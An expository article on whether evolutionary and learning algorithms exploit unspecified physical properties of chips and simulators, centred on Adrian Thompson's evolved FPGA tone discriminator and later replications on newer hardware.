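# Whether evolution and learning exploit the physical properties of the hardware and simulators they run on

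## What a computational substrate is and when it is exploited

A computational substrate is whatever carries out a computation. It may be a silicon chip or some other material, a computer's finite-precision arithmetic, or a simulator that models the physical world in software. Engineers usually work from a specification, a simpler description of the substrate that they intend a solution to rely on, such as Boolean logic for a digital chip or Newtonian mechanics for a physics simulator. The substrate always has properties that the specification leaves out. For example, wires on a chip pick up signals from neighbouring wires, and a simulator that advances in discrete steps gets fast motions slightly wrong.

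Human designers mostly stay within the specification because it is what they can reason about, but automatic search does not involve such reasoning. Since the 1990s, researchers who have used computers to produce circuits, robot controllers and programs by trying and scoring candidates have reported solutions that work only because of some property missing from the specification. Such solutions exploit their substrate. The exact definition of exploitation depends on how the search works.

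### Evolutionary search and gradient descent

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them and retains the ones that score best. *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?*, a textbook chapter by Eiben and Smith, divides the process into variation and selection. Variation includes mutation, which changes one candidate, and recombination, which mixes two or more. In selection, the offspring compete with the older candidates for places in the next generation. The cycle repeats until some candidate is good enough or the algorithm reaches a computing limit. A candidate can be anything a computer can copy and alter, such as a list of numbers, the text of a program or the bits that configure a chip.

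The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's measured behaviour into its score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, gives the example of a legged robot whose score might be the distance it walks before it falls. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a more exact fitness function in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995). He wanted a simulated network of very fast logic gates to produce a slow, regular square wave, with half a millisecond at 1 and half a millisecond at 0. If the output changed at times t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, the error was the average of |(tₙ − tₙ₋₁) − 0.0005 s|, and the fitness was one divided by that error. The formula does not include how the gates produce the timing.

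Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, makes no random changes. The candidate is a list of numerical parameters w, and a loss L(w) measures how bad its outputs are. The procedure calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves them all a small step downhill, replacing w with w − a∇L(w), where a is the step size. The calculation normally uses the network's equations, which are its specification, so a quirk of the chip that does not appear in them can influence training only by altering the numbers that go into them. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the slope is often estimated from the results of trials, so anything that affects those results also affects the estimate. Where such estimates are too noisy to be useful, Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook on evolving neural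 networks, suggest ignoring gradients and using "black-box" methods such as evolutionary algorithms, which need only the score.

### How digital design hides physics

A transistor is an analog device whose output varies continuously, in continuous time. But logic gates made of transistors amplify so strongly that most inputs quickly drive the output to one of two extremes, which engineers read as 0 and 1. The output takes some nanoseconds to get there, and during that time it is neither 0 nor 1. Boolean logic describes the circuit only if nothing else responds to those in-between voltages.

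This goes wrong most easily when a circuit has feedback. If a gate's output can return to its own input before the gate has settled, the loop may oscillate or hover between states. Designers therefore let feedback through only at set instants, usually on the tick of a clock, a regular signal sent to the whole circuit. The gates settle between ticks, so each holds a clear 0 or 1 when the next tick arrives. Designs without a global clock use local signals between neighbouring parts instead. The exact delay of a gate, its temperature and the stray capacitance between two wires then don't affect the answer, as long as they stay within tolerance.

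Thompson regarded the clock and modularity, the division of a circuit into parts with few and simple interactions, as constraints that designers accept because their models of components are imperfect. He proposed dropping such constraints wherever they limited an evolving circuit. Designers try to avoid brief false pulses, signal leakage between wires and half-settled states, but Thompson argued that artificial evolution could use all of these. It could also use properties that a designer could never know about, such as internal delays that can't be observed from outside the chip, or whatever function a defective part happened to perform.

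He had in mind the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip on which a string of configuration bits sets what each logic cell does and how the wires connect. If a cell can compute any of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, four bits choose the function, and other bits route the signals. An evolutionary algorithm can treat the whole string as a genome.

It can then score a genome by extrinsic or intrinsic evaluation, terms Thompson credits to Hugo de Garis. In extrinsic evaluation, a software simulation of the chip supplies the score, and only the final configuration goes onto real hardware. The search can therefore use only what the simulation contains, including its mistakes. A solution that relies on those mistakes does worse in the physical world, a loss roboticists call the reality gap. In intrinsic evaluation, every candidate configures the real chip, and the score comes from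 what that chip does, so any of the chip's physical properties can affect the search. Thompson foresaw that a circuit evolved on one FPGA might fail on another of the same model, because no two silicon chips are the same. His later circuit for telling two audio tones apart did partly fail in this way. A transplant test runs a solution unchanged on a second, nominally equivalent substrate.

### Three conditions

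A solution exploits a property of its substrate when

1. its performance depends on the property, so that a change in the property alone would change the score;
2. the property lies outside the specification;
3. selection kept the dependence because it raised the score.

A solution can depend on a physical property without exploiting it. Every electronic device stops working at some temperature, but this sensitivity is a by-product that nobody selected for, so it does not meet the selection condition. Evolved solutions also have many by-products. A controller that has only run at room temperature may need room temperature because none of its ancestors ran at any other, even though needing it brought no advantage. A failed transplant test therefore does not establish exploitation by itself. There must also be evidence that candidates with the dependence outscored candidates without it.

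Deliberate use of a physical property is not exploitation, because it fails the specification condition. An engineer who builds an amplifier relies on the analog response of a transistor, but that response is in the data sheet and the engineer means to rely on it. Thompson's programme is a harder case, since he wanted evolution to use the physics of the chip. His circuits could still exploit the chip, because allowing evolution to use any physical property does not specify which properties a circuit should rely on. A circuit that uses an internal delay nobody knows about is exploiting the chip, even if the experimenter welcomes it. The term therefore implies no blame, since exploitation ruins some experiments and is the aim of others.

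A badly chosen fitness function looks similar from outside, since the experimenter gets a high score and a useless result. This case fails the specification condition too, but for a different reason. Everything the solution relies on is in the specification, and the score rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted. When Lehman and colleagues sorted their 32 anecdotes, they put "misspecified fitness functions" in one category and cases in which evolution exploited unknown bugs in software or hardware in another, called "unintended debugging".

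### Three cases

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. For movement on land, he scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, he instead got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving for longer. Sims fixed this by letting each body lose its initial potential energy before he began to reward motion.

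The falling creatures did depend on a property of the simulator, namely gravity, and selection did favour the dependence. But gravity belongs to Newtonian mechanics. A tall block topples on a real floor too, and if Sims had replaced his simulator with a perfect one the creatures would have kept their scores. So this was not exploitation of the substrate, and the fault lay in the score. (Sims's swimmers are another matter, since some of them drew their speed from errors in the way the simulator calculated motion.)

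Peter Krcah later had a similar experience when he tried to evolve jumping in a different simulator. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into static towers. He then scored them by the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air, which improved the score nearly tenfold without jumping. Krcah had changed the score but not the physics, and the creatures evolved a new way to satisfy the new score.

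The second case comes from a graduate class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against one another on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output encoding could express enormous coordinates, so it could request moves very far from the play. It won many games by making such a move right away, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

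If the specification is the rules of the game, this meets the definition. The wins depended on the computers' finite memory, which is not part of a game on an infinite board, and on opponents that stored every empty square between the occupied ones. Both belonged to the environment in which the evolved player was scored, and the player's own moves would have been the same on any machine. That environment is part of the substrate in the sense that a simulator is, but someone who considers the opponents' programs a legitimate target could reasonably call the trick good play.

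It is less certain that this case meets the selection condition. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution discovered the distant move because it led to wins, and Miikkulainen, one of those colleagues, repeats the story briefly in *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, another chapter of the 2025 textbook. Neither account identifies the opponents that the network faced while it was evolving. If those opponents crashed, selection could have favored the move because it won games; otherwise, the network brought its odd opening to the tournament for some other reason and was lucky. The first explanation is the more natural one, but it rests on what people who were there recalled two decades later.

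In the third case, a programmer writes a matrix multiplication for a particular processor. She knows the size of its cache, the small fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and cuts the matrices into blocks that fit. The program slows down on a processor with a smaller cache, so its performance depends on cache size. This is deliberate use rather than exploitation, because she read the cache size in the manual and designed around it, and no selection took place. It would be exploitation if an evolutionary algorithm had arrived at the same program by timing candidates, for a team whose specification was only the programming language. Two identical programs can be classified differently because the definition concerns a program's history and what its designers meant it to rely on, neither of which is visible in the code.

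### The argument from selection

A general reason to expect exploitation is that selection acts on the measured score, and the experimenter's intentions influence selection only through that score. The score depends on the candidate, the chip or simulator that runs it, the test inputs and the measuring instruments, but the specification covers only part of this set-up.

Let S₀(x) be the score that candidate x would get if only the specified properties affected it, and S(x) the score it does get. The difference, D(x) = S(x) − S₀(x), is the contribution of everything unspecified. If D is the same for every candidate, S and S₀ rank the candidates in the same order, and the unspecified properties do not influence the search. If D differs between a candidate and its slightly altered copy, the one with the larger D has an advantage that the specification does not account for. Selection can keep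 that advantage and build on it in the next generation. Selection can therefore act on any property whose contribution to the score varies with small changes to the candidate.

Designers use the clock to keep D at zero for every circuit that obeys the design rules. Without it, D varies from circuit to circuit.

"Open to selection" is much weaker than "selected", and the argument doesn't show how often one leads to the other. The difference in D may be smaller than the measurement noise, or it may require several simultaneous changes, none of which helps alone. Ordinary improvements, which raise S₀, may be larger and easier to find, in which case the search will mostly find those. The argument also doesn't establish how large the effect is. A circuit could satisfy all three conditions even if stray capacitance contributed only a tenth of a per cent of its score.

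Published cases cannot fill this gap on their own. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is "likely the most common way" in which digital evolution surprises people. They may well be right, but their claim concerns surprises, and mainly scores. Their call for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists brought in 90 submissions, from which they chose the best, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened.

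### The price of programmability

Michael Conrad, a computer scientist at Wayne State University, thought that the unspecified part of a substrate might be very useful. In *On design principles for a molecular computer*, he proposed that protein enzymes could make evolvable and more efficient machines for tasks such as pattern recognition. Conrad and Zauner (2003) argue in *Conformation-Based Computing* that programmability, efficiency and evolutionary adaptability are incompatible, so a highly programmable system, such as a conventional computer, must give up some of the other two. By "programmable" they mean that a user can explicitly set the machine's initial state and rules of change by following a finite manual. To make a material behave as the manual specifies, the designer has to suppress whatever else it would do.

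They base their efficiency argument on a count of interactions. A system of n particles can have up to n² interactions, any of which might help solve a problem. In a programmable machine, each component must behave the same way no matter how many others the designer adds. Each can therefore have only a fixed number of inputs, so the number of usable interactions grows as Cn for some constant C. The usable fraction is then C/n, which shrinks as the machine grows. If only K components can be active at a time, as in a serial computer, the fraction falls to K/n².

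The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every possible interaction, whether or not it is useful. An interaction helps only if a search can steer it towards the task; otherwise it is noise. The count makes it plausible that ordinary circuits leave capacity unused, but it doesn't measure how much of that capacity a search could recover.

Conrad and Zauner argue that programs are hard to evolve because they are highly compressed. A machine that turns n-bit inputs into m-bit outputs is equivalent to a table with 2ⁿ rows, and specifying an arbitrary table takes m·2ⁿ bits. For a yes-or-no judgement on black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, that is about 10²⁰ gigabytes. Any program a person could write is therefore an extreme compression of its table, and Conrad and Zauner infer that changing one bit of the program will generally alter many rows at once. Evolution needs changes with mild effects,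 and they conclude that such changes are rare in programs.

I find this step the weakest of the argument.

An amino-acid sequence is also far shorter than a full table of what the protein does, yet many single substitutions leave the protein working. Conrad and Zauner attribute this to folding, in which redundant amino acids and easy replacements reduce the effect of a mutation. If so, a short description need not be fragile, because fragility depends on how changes in the description affect behaviour.

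Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs), raises a related objection in his notes on Conrad's 1988 chapter. He writes that the chapter seems to use wrong mutation rates and to ignore neutral mutations and gene duplications. A neutral mutation changes the genome without changing its score, and a gene duplication lets one copy keep its function while the other changes. Both let a genome change a great deal without passing through a version that doesn't work, and both are easy to implement in software.

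Conrad and Zauner concede that a programmable machine could in principle simulate the forgiving relation between structure and function that makes organisms evolvable, provided that mutations act on the simulated structure and not on the underlying program. But they argue that the simulation takes so much computation that it severely limits evolvability in practice. This makes their objection a practical limit rather than an incompatibility, and the limit eases as computers get cheaper.

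Ordinary code is also less brittle than the argument implies. GenProg, a program-repair system that Lehman and colleagues describe, often repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the variants that pass the most tests. But it starts from programs that people wrote and that mostly work, so its success is better evidence that code can survive small changes than that a long series of them can build something new.

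## A digital chip used as an analog circuit

The best-known experiment on how much of a chip's unspecified physics a search can use is Thompson's evolution of a circuit that tells two audio tones apart. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) presented the circuit as the first FPGA configuration to be evolved intrinsically, with every candidate running on the real chip.

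### The task, the chip and the score

The chip was a pre-release version of the Xilinx XC6216, an array of 64 × 64 cells. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the array. Each cell can compute any Boolean function of two inputs and exchanges signals with its neighbours to the north, east, south and west. It can also pass a signal straight across itself while it computes something else. Eighteen bits configure each cell, so the genome for the 100 cells was a string of 1,800 bits. Signals travel only one way along the chip's internal connections, so no string of bits can join two outputs and damage the chip, and the algorithm could try any configuration.

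The input was a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Ideally, the output would go to a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other. An engineer with a clock could do this by counting ticks during each cycle, and a resistor and capacitor outside the chip could also serve as a timer, but Thompson supplied neither. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the input lasts 1 millisecond or 0.1 millisecond. Even if a signal passed through all 100 cells in turn, at 5 nanoseconds each, it would take only half a microsecond, about a hundredth of the time the faster tone stays high in each cycle. The circuit had to produce a much longer delay through feedback, or through something that is not part of the logic. Thompson writes that many people thought this would not be possible.

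The evolutionary algorithm was conventional. It started from 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents picked by rank, so that the best string averaged twice as many offspring as the middle one. It recombined two parents with probability 0.7, taking one parent's bits up to a random point and the other's from there on. Mutation flipped 2.7 bits per string on average.

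To score a candidate, a desktop PC reset the chip to clear any traces of the previous candidate, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in a random order. An analog integrator added up the output voltage over each burst t and gave a reading iₜ. Apart from a constant factor in front, the fitness was

|k₁ · (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz bursts)|

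with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. The formula rewards a large difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Because it takes an absolute value, the output may be high for either tone.

Thompson set the two constants from measurements so that a circuit that just copies its input to its output would score zero. Such a circuit's output is high half the time for either tone, so its two averages should cancel. But the constants imply that the integrator's output was about 0.7 per cent higher for a copied 1 kHz wave than for a copied 10 kHz wave. With both constants equal to 1, this difference made copying a local optimum from which the search could not escape. Selection would then have favoured circuits because of a quirk of the measuring instrument, instead of the quirks of the chip that the experiment was meant to exploit.

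In earlier attempts he had recorded only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, and those runs failed. The integrator helped because an output that was slightly higher, or high slightly more often, now scored higher, so the search could advance by very small steps. Each candidate took five seconds to test, so 5,000 generations of 50 candidates would take about two weeks. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

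### From noise to a clean output

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed how the best circuit in the population behaved as the run went on.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 volts | Steady 5 volts |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts | The same |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steadily high | Copy of the input |
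| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low | High |

The best of the first 50 circuits produced output that did not depend on its input, and it scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, Boolean logic could no longer describe the circuit's behaviour. The ripple on its output was faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, so the voltage wavered a little below its normal high level. By generation 1,400, the algorithm had replaced the tidy behaviour of generation 1,100 with messier behaviour that separated the tones better on average. Thompson writes that the waveforms around generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output also swapped polarity sometime before generation 2,800, which was possible because the score used an absolute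 value. Rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. Another thousand generations brought no visible change, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

The 50 strings had become genetically similar before the score began to rise. Most of the progress therefore came from changing a few bits at a time in similar strings rather than from recombining very different designs. This conflicts with the usual account of genetic algorithms but agrees with a theory by Inman Harvey that Thompson had used to set the mutation rate.

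### Thirty-two cells

Thompson next looked for the parts of the circuit that mattered. He traced every path of wires and function units that could lead to the output and discarded the rest, which removed about half the circuit. Then he ran a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its function output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the fitness again. If the fitness fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. (The general logic of such tests belongs to the later discussion of how researchers detect exploitation.)

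Clamping any one of several cells in the top-left corner did too little harm for the measurement to detect, but clamping all of them together did noticeable harm. For these cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

At the end, 32 cells remained, including some that had no wired path to the output and that the first round of pruning had already removed from the diagram. Clamping one of these unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused unwanted pulses or a small delay when the tone changed. Clamping the function output of another, at the bottom right, badly degraded the circuit, although no neighbouring cell used that output as an input. Two active signals did pass through that cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells influenced their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic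 coupling, but he had no measurement to show which.

The small number of working cells may itself be a result of evolution. In algorithms of this kind, circuits tend to drift towards forms that most mutations don't harm, and fewer mutations can harm a circuit that relies on fewer cells.

### Temperature and position

The chip's case was at about 31 °C during evolution, give or take 5 degrees. At that temperature, the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any input above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any input below 1.6 kHz. The task's two tones were well outside the range between those frequencies, where the output pulsed and was low more of the time as the frequency fell. Thompson heated the chip with a nearby 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening.

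The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which the population had evolved. Heating and cooling moved the boundary between "low" and "high" tones without destroying it. At 43.0 °C the output dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time during the 10 kHz tone, and at 23.5 °C it jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time during the 1 kHz tone. The circuit was sensitive to temperature because its only timer was the natural speed of its components, which varies with temperature.

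In the other test, Thompson loaded the final population into a completely different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best at the old position lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population immediately scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect. After 100 more generations, the population had a perfect circuit for the new region. When he moved this population back to the original corner, the new best circuit lost fitness, but another member behaved perfectly.

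The 7 per cent loss shows that the fine adjustment of a given circuit depended on where it sat. But the effect that made timing possible must have existed in both regions, because close relatives of the circuit could use it in either, so it cannot have been a flaw unique to one corner of one chip.

### How the circuit times a pulse

In 1996 nobody knew how the circuit measured anything as slow as an audio tone. In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that answered most of the question.

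Thompson and Layzell first treated the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates and drew a logic diagram. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, with feedback loops that break the rules of digital design. In many of the gates, one input can determine the output regardless of the others, as a 0 on any input of an AND gate makes its output 0. They saw that whenever the circuit's input was 1, a cascade of such gates cut every feedback loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, each gate in those parts should settle to a fixed value and stay there until the input returned to 0.

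The remaining part, C, was a loop around a multiplexer, which is a switch that passes on one of its two inputs. While part B was static, the multiplexer fed its output back to itself with a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. Such a loop can oscillate for a while, but it is most stable when it holds a constant value. The circuit's output comes from this loop, so the researchers could observe the loop directly.

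They found that the output changes only when the input falls from 1 to 0. The circuit also responds correctly to single pulses, although it was never selected for this. After one short pulse the output goes high, further short pulses leave it there, and a single long pulse returns it to low. When a pulse ends, the output oscillates briefly and settles at the right level within 200 nanoseconds. The length of the gaps between pulses has no effect.

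This was hard to reconcile with the diagram. The input stays high for about 500 microseconds per cycle at 1 kHz and about 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. If parts A and B settle within 20 nanoseconds, they do not change for more than 99.9 per cent of even the shorter pulse. Yet 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ends, the output depends on how long the pulse lasted.

Thompson and Layzell therefore checked in several ways whether the circuit was inactive. Its power consumption fell back to the resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes changed or stopped the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still working, and saw no activity. Very short pulses could still have been circulating inside the chip and dying out before they reached the pin. To test for these, they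 designed a small detector by hand, using two cells of the FPGA itself, and found none in any loop.

Next they tried to reproduce the circuit in a software simulation and in other hardware. The simulation never separated the tones, even when they varied the time delays and stray capacitances over a wide range, but it did confirm that the circuit settles within a few tens of nanoseconds. A version built from separate multiplexer chips also failed, although it imitated both the way the FPGA implements its gates and the relative delays between them.

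The circuit's ancestry provided a more useful clue. They searched the records of the run for the first circuit that had responded to frequency at all. Its output was steadily low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed details such as the direction from which a cell took an input that its function did not use.

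Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit. When the input falls, part A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of its oscillation differ according to the length of the pulse. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this process in simulation, and it relies on exact delays along the connections from A to B and C. The unconnected cells lie next to these connections or form part of them, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping those cells on the chip. This explains where the cells affect the circuit, but not the physical means by which they do so.

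The one step the two authors could not explain was how the circuit keeps track of the pulse's length while none of its gates switch. They ruled out circuit activity, including short pulses and beats between oscillations. They also ruled out metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1, and slow changes caused by the chip heating itself. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse and so altered the state from which part A began to oscillate, but they could not confirm this.

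The pair of ancestors is the best evidence that this circuit exploited its substrate in the full sense. According to Boolean logic, the two should have behaved identically, but on the chip one of them responded to frequency, and all the later improvement built on that response. Chance could have preserved such a mutation for a few generations, but its survival through thousands of generations of selection for telling tones apart is hard to explain except by its effect on the score. The evidence is less direct for the unconnected cells. Selection may have favoured their settings because they adjusted the delays usefully, or it may have adapted the rest of the circuit to whatever those cells happened to do.

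The analysis also helped assess whether the circuit would keep working. An evolved circuit that works for five seconds might still fail after a month, because feedback loops can start behaving differently after a long quiet period. In this circuit, each high half-cycle of the input returns the gates to the same fixed state, so Thompson and Layzell judged such delayed failures highly unlikely, even though they did not know what the timing effect was.

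### Corrections to popular accounts

Some details of the experiment have changed in popular retellings. Freethought Blogs' *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* (2007) describes a circuit of 37 logic gates, five of them disconnected from the rest, and states that the chip could no longer separate the tones when Thompson disabled any one of the five. Thompson reports 32 cells. Perhaps someone added the five to a total that already included them. Disabling most of the unconnected cells had only a small effect, and just one caused severe trouble.

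The circuit worked perfectly over a range of about 10 degrees. At the two temperatures Thompson reports outside that range, it made brief errors on one of the two tones. Later claims about temperature are even further from what Thompson reported. A reader's comment under Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) calls the circuit tricky because of one-degree changes in room temperature, and other accounts say it worked at only one temperature.

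The circuit did worse on other chips, though it did not fail completely when Thompson and Layzell tried it on a second XC6216.

A commenter on the forum Hacker News, rkagerer, describes the circuit as more compact than anything a human engineer would ever come up with, and credits it with electromagnetic effects between unconnected parts. Thompson suggested electromagnetic coupling as one of two possible mechanisms, but nobody established it. He was also more careful about size. He thought it reasonable to say that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task, but admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. He did not compare his circuit with a conventional design, so the experiment doesn't measure how much space the unusual physics saved.

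### Repeating the experiment on newer chips

For about two decades, hardly anyone could repeat the work. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) attributes this mainly to Xilinx discontinuing the XC6200 family soon after Thompson's results. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit in that family did, but later manufacturers kept this secret and often encrypted the bits. An earlier review had blamed slow testing and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Those problems are real, but researchers cannot start this work without knowing what the bits do.

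Hobbyist engineers removed this obstacle by working out the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap low-power FPGA. Whitley and colleagues used a 6 × 16 block of its logic tiles, whereas Thompson had used a 10 × 10 square. They enabled one of the eight logic elements in each tile, let it take signals from its eight nearest neighbours, and supplied no clock. Loading a candidate circuit took about 3.5 seconds.

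The first task was simply to make the output voltage change as much as possible between consecutive samples. A population of 50 improved greatly over 100 generations, although it did not reach the very fast triangle wave that would have scored highest. The improvement was enough to show that the method works on modern hardware.

Their second task was an oscillator with a set frequency f. A microcontroller counted the pulses n that arrived in one second, and the fitness was 1/|f − n|. The best score climbed to a quarter of its maximum in 70 generations, then jumped to the maximum within five more. On an oscilloscope, however, the winning circuit's output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals. Its measured frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz. Thompson's formula for his simulated oscillator in 1995, which Whitley and colleagues describe as identical to theirs, averaged the error of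 each interval between changes, so an irregular rhythm lowered the fitness. A count over a whole second does not measure regularity. This difference may explain the irregularity better than the new chip does. Whitley and colleagues suggest several explanations, including the short test and the chip's smaller transistors.

They also tested how well circuits transfer between chips. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz on four chips of the same model, a spread of about 6 per cent, so even nominally identical chips differ enough to affect a circuit without a clock. The evolved oscillator did much worse, producing no measurable output on two other chips and running at about 30 kHz (± 5 kHz) on a third, with a different signal strength. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts. The circuit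 recovered as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, it produced no output for several minutes, until the chip had nearly warmed up again.

This evolved circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's, but it is only one example and was unstable even on its own chip. It was also exposed to larger temperature changes than Thompson's was.

Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone discriminator when they published. A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) mapped the layout of Thompson's chip onto an iCE40, repeated his experiment and evolved a circuit that separates the tones. Its method could also load over 130 times more configurations per second than earlier approaches. This second success, on a much newer chip from another manufacturer, makes it unlikely that Thompson's result depended on some peculiarity of the XC6216.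 It is weak evidence about the mechanism, since a circuit on a different chip may keep time in a different way.

*BitstreamEvolution*, an open-source toolchain for the same chip family, lets users evolve circuits on an iCE40 board and measure their output with a small microcontroller.

### Evolving on several chips at once

Thompson attributed the fragility to test conditions that he could change. If circuits are tested on only one chip at one temperature, selection does not penalize dependence on either. At the end of the 1996 paper, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature and with varying supply voltages. The chips could work in parallel, so the extra tests need not slow the search.

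He carried out a smaller version with Layzell, which they published as Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. According to Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of student slides about the experiment, the task was again to separate 1 kHz from 10 kHz in a 10 × 10 area, but each candidate ran on four FPGAs at the same time. For each chip c the score E_c was the difference between the output levels for the two tones, minus a penalty if the output kept switching during a single tone. The overall fitness was the lowest of the four scores:

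F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

If fitness were the average score across the chips, a circuit could make up for a poor result on one chip with excellent results on the others. Because fitness is the minimum score, a circuit relying on an effect that helps on three chips but fails on the fourth gets only its score on the fourth.

The search procedure was simpler than in 1996. The program worked on one circuit at a time, making three random changes to it, testing it, and undoing the changes if the score had fallen. Silva and Floriano report that the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes in temperature, and that nobody could explain exactly why it worked.

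Unlike in 1996, the experimenters also provided a clock, and evolution could set each cell to use it or not. A clock's timing varies far less between chips and temperatures than the natural speed of the cells does. The result is therefore harder to interpret, because the robust circuit's stability may come from the four chips, from the clock, or from both together, if evolving on four chips led the search to favor circuits that used the clock.

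A circuit that works on several chips may still exploit their physical properties, as long as those properties are the same on all of them. If every XC6216 has the same stray capacitance in the same place, a circuit can depend on it and still pass all four tests. This may not matter to an engineer who only needs the circuit to run on that model, but it will matter to someone who wants to analyse it in a simulator or make it in another factory.

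### Mixing hardware with simulation

Adrian Stoica's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory dealt with this problem by adding a simulator to the test. *Mixtrinsic Evolution* (Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen, 2000) used a programmable chip whose configuration connects individual transistors instead of ready-made logic gates. The group set a very small task, which was to evolve an AND gate from one cell of the chip. They used 30 candidates and 30 generations, with about 20 runs in simulation and about 20 in hardware.

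Both sets of runs produced circuits that failed when moved between the simulator and the chip. Of the two best simulated circuits from the last generation, the higher-scoring one failed on the real chip and the other worked. A circuit from the hardware runs gave a correct AND response on the chip but not in the simulator. The authors list many possible reasons, including simplified transistor models and instruments that disturb the circuit they measure. They also describe candidates that passed only because an earlier candidate had left electric charge on the chip, and that did worse when tested alone. Thompson had reset his chip before each test to guard against this.

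Stoica and colleagues then combined "extrinsic" evaluation, in the simulator, with "intrinsic" evaluation, on the chip, and called the method "mixtrinsic". In one version, each candidate ran in both settings, and its fitness was the average of the two scores. In the other, each candidate was assigned to one setting or the other with equal probability, so a family of circuits that worked in only one would eventually be tested in the other and score poorly. In all five runs of each version, the best six circuits of the final generation responded similarly in the simulator and on the chip.

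The result is encouraging, though it rests on ten runs and a circuit simple enough for a student to design. A circuit that must work both in the simulator and on the chip cannot rely on physics that the simulator leaves out or on the simulator's mistakes. The method therefore requires a reasonably good model of the chip, which Thompson did not have for the effect his circuit used, and it loses any advantage the missing physics might have offered.

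Stoica and colleagues also tried the reverse. They explicitly rewarded circuits for working well in hardware and badly in simulation, for example by dividing one score by the other. In preliminary runs, a small search easily found circuits that worked on the chip and failed in the simulator.

Even when chip and model agree, the test itself can have gaps. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) describes logic gates that passed their tests but were of little use. One OR gate responded properly to the input changes used during its evolution but very slowly to others. A NAND gate was correct over microseconds but wrong over seconds, because it relied on charge that had not yet leaked away. An AND gate gave weak output when it had to drive a copy of itself. No human designer would call these working gates, but the score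 did not include the requirements they failed.

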